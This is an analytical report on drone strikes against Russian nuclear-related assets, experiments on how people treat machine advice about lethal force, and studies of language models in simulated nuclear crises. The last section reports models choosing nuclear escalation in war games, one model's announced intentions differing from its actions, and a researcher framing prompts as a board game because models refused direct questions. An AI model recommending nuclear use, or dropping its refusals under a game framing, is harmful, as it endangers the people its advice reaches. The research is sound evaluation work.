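A year before Spiderweb, Ukrainian drones attacked two radar stations that detect ballistic missiles aimed at Russia. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) dates the first attack, at Armavir near the Black Sea, to 22 May 2024. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of the station's two radars. Days later, a drone attacked the station at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. A Ukrainian intelligence source claimed the drone had flown a record distance of more than 1,800 kilometres, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning System in Orenburg* (2024). Images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

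Ukrainian officials said the radars monitored Ukrainian forces, drones and missiles. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, calculated that this was mostly implausible. Because of the Earth's curvature, the radar at Armavir could detect ballistic missiles only over a narrow part of southern Ukraine, including Crimea, and could detect drones only in unlikely circumstances. Ukraine had begun firing American ballistic missiles at Crimea that April, so its explanation is somewhat plausible for Armavir. It is barely plausible for the radar at Orsk, which faces the Middle East and western China.

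Nobody has shown that AI guided these drones. They had little need for it, because a radar building stays in one place and a drone can fly to its coordinates.

Attacks on nuclear-capable aircraft continued in 2026. The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Irreplaceable Bombers Go Up in Flames* reports that satellite images showed two Tu-95s out of action at the Engels-2 base after strikes in July and August. One had lost its tail and the other part of a wing. In late November, Ukraine said it had hit three MiG-31s at Savasleyka, a base it had also struck in August. Russia launches Kinzhal missiles, which can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, from MiG-31s based there. *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that Ukraine did not name the weapon it used and that Russian bloggers guessed at cruise missiles or jet-powered drones. There is no public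 evidence that AI guided the weapons used at either base.

### Two roles and one doctrine

The Tu-95MS is a nuclear bomber that Russia also uses to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. In one Spiderweb video, a drone flies under a bomber's wing, beneath a Kh-101, a conventional missile that also has a nuclear version, the Kh-102. Ukraine therefore had an ordinary military reason to destroy these aircraft. But a nuclear power planning a surprise attack on Russia would also want to destroy bombers on the ground and disable the radars that could detect its missiles. Russian officers have to guess the purpose of such strikes from the damage they see.

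Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, after the radar strikes and before Spiderweb. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons. Two of them, a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies and the use of weapons of mass destruction, do not apply to Ukraine's drone strikes, but the other three might.

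| Condition for possible nuclear use | How the drone strikes compare |
|---|---|
| An adversary's actions affect critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces | Early-warning radars fit this well. Bombers fit it less clearly, because missiles and submarines carry most of the warheads |
| Conventional aggression creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus | The loss of a dozen aircraft hardly amounts to this, though Russia could argue that the war as a whole does |
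| Russia has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross its border | Spiderweb's drones crossed the border in trucks. Ukraine's large long-range raids fit better, but the doctrine doesn't define "massive" |

From 2010, Russia's doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of a state", as PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* explains. The new doctrine's wording on conventional attacks is broader. It also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, a description that could fit Ukraine and its Western suppliers.

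CSIS judges that Spiderweb met the condition on critical infrastructure. This is debatable, since Russia could still have retaliated with nearly all of its strategic warheads. Meeting a condition permits nuclear use but does not require it. The president decides, and one of the doctrine's principles is to keep adversaries uncertain about when and how Russia might act.

### What Russia did

After Spiderweb, Russia's defence ministry claimed to have repelled several of the attacks but admitted that aircraft had caught fire in two regions. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to prevent further escalation, and Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would respond. CSIS found no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture.

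In October 2025 Russia's security services said that foreign partners had supervised Operation Spiderweb and that it had done no significant damage. The SBU called these claims an excuse for failure, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU dismisses Russian 'Spiderweb' operation claims as cover for battlefield failures* (2025). Oleniak, in *Russia claims foreign involvement in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*, reports that the FSB alleged a British role. Under Russia's doctrine, British participation would make Spiderweb a joint attack by a nuclear power. Playing down the damage made it easier for Russia to take no further action.

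Russia's reactions seem to depend more on who it thinks is behind an attack than on what the attack hits. When Ukraine destroyed Tu-22M3 bombers with its own drones in July and August 2023, Moscow issued routine statements, according to CSIS. After the radar strikes, Ryabkov blamed Washington for failing to prevent them and warned of an "asymmetrical response". Russia reacted most forcefully in November 2024, launching the nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile at Ukraine after Ukraine fired Western missiles at conventional targets in Russia. Russia used the Oreshnik again in January 2026, but the Los Angeles Times' *Ukrainian drone attack in Russia kills 1* (2026) connects that launch with progress in talks on Ukraine's future defence, not with a strike on nuclear forces.

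Russia has also moved aircraft. Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei* (2026) quotes an analyst of satellite images who counted 39 Tu-95MS and 11 Tu-160M bombers at Ukrainka on 11 September 2026. Five of them had arrived from Olenya two days earlier. Axe's *Russia just accidentally crashed its first Tu-95 bomber in 11 years* (2026) reports that Russia kept bombing Ukraine, using six bombers in a raid on 8 September. Moscow did not comment on the November strike at Savasleyka. Putin promised that retaliation would "inevitably" follow attacks that month, but IBTimes UK's *Ukraine Claims Airfield Strike Damaged Five Russian Warplanes* reports that he was speaking at a meeting on energy facilities.

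### What the absence of a nuclear response shows

Russia's actual threshold for nuclear use may be much higher than many people feared. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* interprets the 2024 changes as part of a strategy to frighten Ukraine's Western partners. If that is right, the conditions listed in the doctrine are a poor guide to what Russia would do. Russia's behaviour fits this view. On the night of the Savasleyka strike, Russian defences shot down more than 145 drones over the Samara region alone, by the governor's count, and Russia did not treat this as a reason for nuclear use.

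But Russia may also have been closer to a nuclear response than anyone outside knows, and a short run of strikes without one can't rule that out. Suppose ten strikes have occurred, each with the same independent probability *p* of provoking nuclear use. The chance that all ten pass without it is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), so at 95 percent confidence, ten strikes without a nuclear response are compatible with a risk of up to about 26 percent per strike.

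Ten is close to the real number of well-known cases, which is nine: two attacks on bombers in 2023, two on radars, Spiderweb, two at Engels-2 and two at Savasleyka. The 26 percent is an upper limit, not an estimate, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is a good reason to think the true risk is far lower. But the strikes alone are weak evidence of whether the risk is tiny or alarming. If the risk were 1 percent per strike, there would be about a 90 percent chance of ten strikes passing without nuclear use. At 5 percent, that chance would still be about 60 percent, yet another ten strikes would carry a 40 percent chance of nuclear use. It would take about 300 strikes without nuclear use to show with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 percent.

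The record is much better evidence against the most extreme fear, that an attack on nuclear forces would almost automatically bring a nuclear reply. If each strike had a 50 percent chance of provoking one, the chance of ten strikes without a nuclear reply would be less than one in a thousand.

Treating the strikes as independent probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The same president decides each time how to respond, and he may have concluded in 2023 that Ukrainian drone strikes on bombers do not justify nuclear use. His responses to later strikes would then mostly repeat that decision, and would reveal little about what he would do if Russia were losing the war or believed that NATO was about to attack. Ukraine also chooses its targets. The United States formally told Kyiv that it was concerned about the radar strikes. If such warnings lead Ukraine to avoid the most dangerous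 targets, the record leaves out the attacks most likely to provoke a nuclear response.

Counting responses also misses harm that comes later. Russia may not respond to a strike that damages a radar, but until it repairs the radar, it has one less way to check a false alarm from another sensor. Russia has not released its records of alert levels and leaders' discussions after each strike. These would be much better evidence of the danger than a count of strikes, because they could show how close Russia came to retaliating.

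## Experiments and surveys on how people use machine advice about force

One Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each man Lavender recommended. He may have trusted the software too much, or he may have been hurrying because his superiors wanted more targets. We can't tell from his testimony, because nobody recorded what he would have decided without the software. Experiments can help separate these explanations by asking people for a judgment before they see the machine's advice.

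### How an experiment separates deference from refusal

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a system more than its reliability justifies, so following good advice does not count. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's output in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the system is better.

Trusting a machine too much or too little can kill people. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification of the US Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings made these accidents more likely. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian,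 but the crew rejected the identification.

To distinguish automation bias from algorithm aversion, an experimenter asks a participant to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy, gives advice, and then lets the participant change the answer. A participant who abandons a right answer because of wrong advice shows automation bias. If the participant keeps a wrong answer despite right advice, the cause may be algorithm aversion or just confidence in the first answer. The experimenter learns little about either bias when the advice matches the first answer.

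### Nine countries and a little knowledge of AI

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom to classify aircraft. Participants practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". Horowitz and Kahn described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants in a control condition received no advice and could not change their answer.

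Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. "Background" combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

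The upper end of that curve is uncertain because few participants had much AI background. Only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1. Switching less is also not always better, since some of the advice was right. The results for participants who had done badly during practice are better evidence that background helps. The accuracy of their switching in response to AI advice rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

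Participants averaged 53 percent correct in practice, and guessing would have produced about 50 percent, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The experiment is a better guide to how people treat a machine's advice when they are unsure than to how a trained analyst would treat it.

### Cadets compared with the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Military Academy. They offered 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course a tiny amount of course credit to take part, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

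| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Changed their answer after advice, in the summary statistics | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, in the discussion of results | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice in easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper gives two sets of switching rates without explaining why, but in both, cadets changed their answers about 60 percent as often as the public. The difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice is more informative. It comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and is adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap.

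It is less clear that cadets were better at judging when to trust an adviser. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the experiment randomised the adviser's correctness separately, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Responding to a claim about testing is sensible if the claim is true, but a manufacturer's exaggeration could influence the cadets in the same way.

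Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of cases, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure appears to include people who agreed with the advice from the start. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, about the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice. If the advice was correct in half of those rounds, the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice 89 percent of the time. More likely, in most of those 229 cases the cadets had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change.

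The study also does not isolate the effect of training. West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. But cadets also differ from the public in nationality and in having been selected by the academy, and they took the survey three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. They were also more sceptical of AI, with more disagreeing than agreeing that it is generally more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. In the adjusted analysis, neither AI background nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the study does not show what made the cadets less likely to follow it.

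### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Two experiments closer to the Gaza cases found aversion to machine advice. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause many civilian casualties. More detailed information removed this difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

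This seriously challenges the assumption that people simply defer to targeting software. But people who prefer a human source don't necessarily catch a machine's mistakes. A reviewer could approve fewer of the machine's targets and still let most of the wrong ones through. Likewise, if detailed information makes people approve more of the machine's targets, their decisions improve only if the additional targets are correct.

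The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that recorded what participants did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. The results suggested that people do not always consider a decision-support system's data, although most researchers assume they do.

### What serving officers say they trust

Surveys can reach more senior people, but they measure attitudes. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges, many with decades of service (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer read nine versions of a scenario in which the US Army uses a new AI technology in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features across the versions, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilian deaths, and who regulated the technology. Officers rated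 their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Average trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest precision to 0.70 at the highest. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when they were highest. International and American regulation each increased trust by about the same amount compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, which is evidence against the idea that fear of an arms race makes officers trust AI.

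Lushenko presents these as findings about strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, and argues that they probably apply to tactical ones too. He points out that senior officers have to connect the two levels, and that a study of senior British officers found broadly similar concerns at both. The survey is weak evidence for either claim, because its scenario concerned a technology in use during a war and it did not vary the level of command. An officer who trusts software to collect intelligence may not trust its advice on whether to start a war. Lushenko acknowledges that other researchers could test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

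Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve AI they do not trust. An officer who distrusts a system may still sign off on a target it recommends if superiors expect approval.

### When a reviewer reduces errors

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce by overturning correct outputs. Suppose a machine classifies 1,000 possible targets and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors and overturns 2 percent of the 900 correct outputs. That leaves 50 errors and adds 18 new ones, so the total falls from 100 to 68. If the reviewer instead overturns 10 percent of the correct outputs, that adds 90 new errors and the total rises to 140.

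If the machine's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *o* of its correct outputs, then the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*. Review lowers the error rate only if *o* is less than *ce*/(1 − *e*). The table assumes that the reviewer corrects half of the errors and overturns 5 percent of the correct outputs.

| Machine's error rate | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors after review | Review helps if the reviewer overturns less than |
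|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 59 | 1.0% of correct outputs |
| 10% | 100 | 95 | 5.6% |
| 30% | 300 | 185 | 21.4% |

The same reviewer can improve the results of an inaccurate machine and worsen those of an accurate one. Correcting half of the machine's errors doesn't prove skill, because a reviewer who decided by coin toss would also correct about half of them and overturn about half of the correct outputs.

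However, the total gives every error the same weight. Wrongly approving a house for bombing can kill a family, while wrongly rejecting a real target often means only that an analyst has to look again. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, and all the machine's errors are wrong approvals, the reviewer in the first row reduces the harm from 200 units to 149, even though the number of errors almost triples. A wrong rejection could be deadlier when an operator is defending a city against drones. An army needs to measure both kinds of error and decide how much each matters before it can tell whether its reviewers are helping.

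### Conditions the experiments leave out

No participant in the aircraft experiments was tired from months of war, had a quota to meet or could kill anyone. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey also did not reproduce the anxiety and sleep loss of a real crisis. Fatigue and quotas would probably make reviewers approve more. Real deaths could make them more careful, but anger at the enemy could make them less so.

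The aircraft experiments may also understate automation bias because the advice they gave participants was wrong so often. A working system would be right most of the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiments also could not detect failures to act when a system gives no alert, such as missing a threat because the software did not flag it.

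An organisation can also produce hasty approvals even when no individual is biased. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures might tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. They think early reports that people decided on Lavender's targets within seconds were probably wrong, and that the way the system was used reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. If so, better training for reviewers would not have solved the problem, because the commanders had set the standard.

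### Which safeguards the results support

The evidence best supports giving people independent information. Kahn and colleagues cite research on automation bias which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and check it for themselves. It also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. A targeting interface should therefore give reviewers both the software's reasons for its rating and evidence they can check, such as who is using a phone now.

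Giving reviewers more time is a sensible precaution, though it would help little if they had nothing to check. These experiments did not isolate the effect of time. In the nine-country study, people with AI advice switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so either could explain the increase.

The results are consistent with a benefit from training but do not establish one. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. An army could test whether such training works by randomly assigning some reviewers to a course and comparing how often trained and untrained reviewers catch errors and overturn correct outputs.

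Even careful review might not prevent large-scale destruction if software greatly increases the number of lawful targets. Shereshevsky considers this a deeper danger than automation bias, though his argument is theoretical, not experimental. One remedy he discusses is to presume that a strike based on software recommendations is illegal if expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Both are untested, and he warns that they could encourage the defending side to place more forces among civilians.

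The right to refuse machine advice is also untested under pressure from a superior. Participants in the aircraft experiments could reject advice without consequences for themselves, unlike an officer whose commander wants more targets by morning. Researchers could require some participants to justify every rejection to a superior, then check whether they approve more wrong targets than participants who can refuse freely.

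## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Researchers have tested what they recommend in simulated nuclear crises, and the results depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than one in 10,000 answers to one set of crisis questions, but in nearly every run of another experiment.

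### How the simulations work

In the usual design, a model plays the leader of a country. Each turn, it reads a description of the crisis and picks from a fixed list of actions that runs from diplomacy to nuclear war. A program works out the consequences and describes the new situation. After several turns, researchers score how far each model escalated.

This line of work began in 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, and all five models they tested escalated. Elbaum and Panter (2025) explain in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

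In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models acted for two imaginary nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided.

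The models chose from 30 actions. They saw a description of each action but not the number Payne had assigned to it. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a first nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities 1,000. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that raised them by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

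### Nuclear use in 95 percent of the games

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games (20 of 21), meaning that at least one side reached 450 or more. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The count of games with "nuclear use" includes threats to destroy cities (levels 850 and 950) as well as actual strikes. Payne says that models made such threats three times without anyone having crossed the nuclear threshold. If this happened in three different games and no strike followed, nuclear weapons would have been used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent. The count also includes actions that reached 450 only by accident. Payne also gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides at least signalled with nuclear weapons, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

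Individual decisions at this level were much rarer. Payne lists 28 such decisions out of about 650, not counting any made on the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11 percent.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which an enemy strike appeared imminent. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents raised its chosen actions from 725 and 950 on the escalation scale. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Nuclear escalation seldom made the opponent back down. After an action at 450 or above, it de-escalated 14 percent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 18 percent by another.

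### The effect of deadlines

Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were told that the crisis would end after 12 to 20 turns and that the side with more territory at that point would win.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
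| Average level of action, no deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average level of action, deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Share of its games in which it reached 450 | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Highest level it chose | 850 | 950 | 1,000 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior far more than that of the other models. It reached 450 in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Opponents that predicted restraint based on GPT-5.2's earlier moves were badly wrong about its final moves.

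The games with deadlines also used different stories, and some pushed the models towards nuclear use. In one, the models read that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that they had to consider all options when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The mineral contest is the best evidence that deadlines matter, because its text has no mention of nuclear weapons, yet GPT-5.2 still reached between 450 and 725 in both of its games. A cleaner test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

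Payne concludes that the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. The game's rules are another possible explanation. More escalatory actions gained territory, and concessions lost it. Threats against cities had little effect on territory until a player had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear combat reduced both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count against a player. A player who wanted to win therefore had good reason to use nuclear weapons and no reason to make concessions. Human players might have done the same, but the study had none for comparison.

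### A benchmark of single questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models without an opponent or a score. The team, from CSIS and the US company Scale AI, asked the models for one recommendation at a time and named real countries. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, other states' nuclear programmes and whether to build a bomb. Varying the countries and wording in these scenarios produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

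In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend one of five options, which were not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. There was no correct answer, so the researchers measured how often each model picked one of the two nuclear options. The share ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu AI's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. A model that answered at random would have picked a nuclear option 40 percent of the time and nuclear use 20 percent of the time.

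Threatening to use nuclear weapons can be reasonable advice. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. Gemini rejected a nuclear first strike as disproportionate and recommended threatening one if the attacks continued. Some human strategists would probably give the same advice. The study collected no answers from experts, so it can't show whether the models threaten too readily.

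Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear options was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Wording had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. This increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The change was not statistically significant for the other five models.

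Repeating a prompt often changed the model's answer. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once could therefore get a recommendation that a second try would reverse. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, so agreement between runs does not indicate caution.

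### One model, very different results

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models only the last move of a ten-round game. The model advises a country with nuclear weapons against one that has none. Launching wins immediately, the other country cannot retaliate, and the prompt never mentions civilians or morality. GPT-5.2 was also one of the nine models, so its results can be compared across all three studies.

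| Test | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|
| Single questions about realistic crises | Use in under 0.01% of answers, threats in 15% |
| Games of many turns, no deadline | Reached 450 in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Games of many turns, with a deadline | Reached 450 in 8 of 8 |
| Last move against a defenceless opponent | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on the language and the score |

The figures measure somewhat different things, but they vary far too widely for any one of them to show GPT-5.2's general tendency to recommend nuclear use. They are consistent with a model whose recommendations depend strongly on what the task rewards.

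Models behaved differently under identical rules, so rewards don't fully explain the results. When the country was already winning and had no need to launch, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Touchent presented the task as an academic board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore partly reflect the game framing, and the same model might refuse to advise an officer who asked directly about a strike.

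OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the three models Payne used. Other studies have tested some of the newer ones. Jensen and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Touchent included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Neither study repeated Payne's games or covered the companies' releases from the second half of 2026. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are from the same company and generation, is a good reason not to assume that older results apply to newer models.

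### Whether simple changes reduce escalation

Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reran part of the 2024 experiment with changes any user could make. In some runs, they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In others, they added an instruction to think through risks or de-escalation before acting. They ran each version ten times.

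| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only about 8 percent. The original set-up produced an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six nuclear actions in every ten games with eight countries. With the instruction to consider de-escalation, there were no nuclear actions.

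Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too narrow to support that. They tested one small model, Mistral-7B, in one scenario that began peacefully. They call it a hard test because the model had little safety training and should have been difficult to restrain. But a small model that escalates without much reason may also be easy to restrain, while GPT-5.2 gave detailed reasons for its strikes. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that surrendered to every demand would have scored very well.

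The result does show that a few words can change a model's behaviour a great deal, in either direction. Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the option of an unnecessary launch, an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. Lowering the temperature also has a limit, because it makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is sensible.

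### Objections to the simulations

Nobody dies in these tests, and people destroy cities without hesitation in board games, where the stakes are also fictional. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That could be true, but an invented crisis would not frighten people much either, so war games with human players have the same weakness.

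The fixed lists leave out much of what a real government would try. Jensen and colleagues mention conditional negotiation, talks with allies, private signals and requests for more information. To test how much this mattered, they added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all four subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives, most of which combined listed options or attached conditions to them. Only one had a nuclear element. The lists therefore distort the answers somewhat, but they probably did not create the main pattern of frequent threats and rare use.

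Training texts are a more difficult problem, because models learn from Cold War strategy, histories, thrillers and film plots in which crises tend to escalate. The leaders in Payne's simulation were a young, Harvard-educated president and an unpredictable premier of humble origins, who strongly resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. A model could be continuing a familiar story instead of assessing the situation. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the roles did not cause the differences between models, but the shared setting could still have made all of them more aggressive.

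Touchent's experiment supports the idea that associations in the training texts matter. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned moral cost and millions of lives, although the prompt contained nothing about either. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may be the cause, but cannot confirm this without access to the training data.

There is also no public evidence that any state lets a language model decide on nuclear use. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision.

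Defenders of the research answer that a model can influence a decision without making it. Armed forces already use these systems. The Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025, and Jensen and colleagues cite a March 2026 Washington Post report whose headline called Claude "central" to the US campaign in Iran. Elbaum and Panter give the example of an officer at US European Command who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If the model lists a nuclear threat but omits a private message to Moscow, it has narrowed the commander's options before the commander sees the list. This is a good reason to study the models' tendencies, but none of these experiments measured a human decision, and tests of how soldiers treat machine advice have had mixed results.

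### What evidence from real advisory use would be needed

The most direct evidence would be records of what military staffs ask language models and how they use the answers. The records would need to include the model's version, its standing instructions, the documents it could search, the exact question, the reply, and the options that reached the commander. They would show whether officers ask about escalation and whether they copy, edit or discard the replies. Armed forces hold these records and have reasons to keep them secret, but they could let cleared researchers publish totals.

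Records alone can't show what a staff would have recommended without the model. To find out, an armed force could run the same crisis exercise with many staffs and give a model to half of them at random. Officers would write down their preferred options before seeing its advice, and experts who did not know which staffs had used it would rate the final plans. The exercise should use the model with the same standing instructions and added documents that staffs normally give it, because these can change its behaviour.

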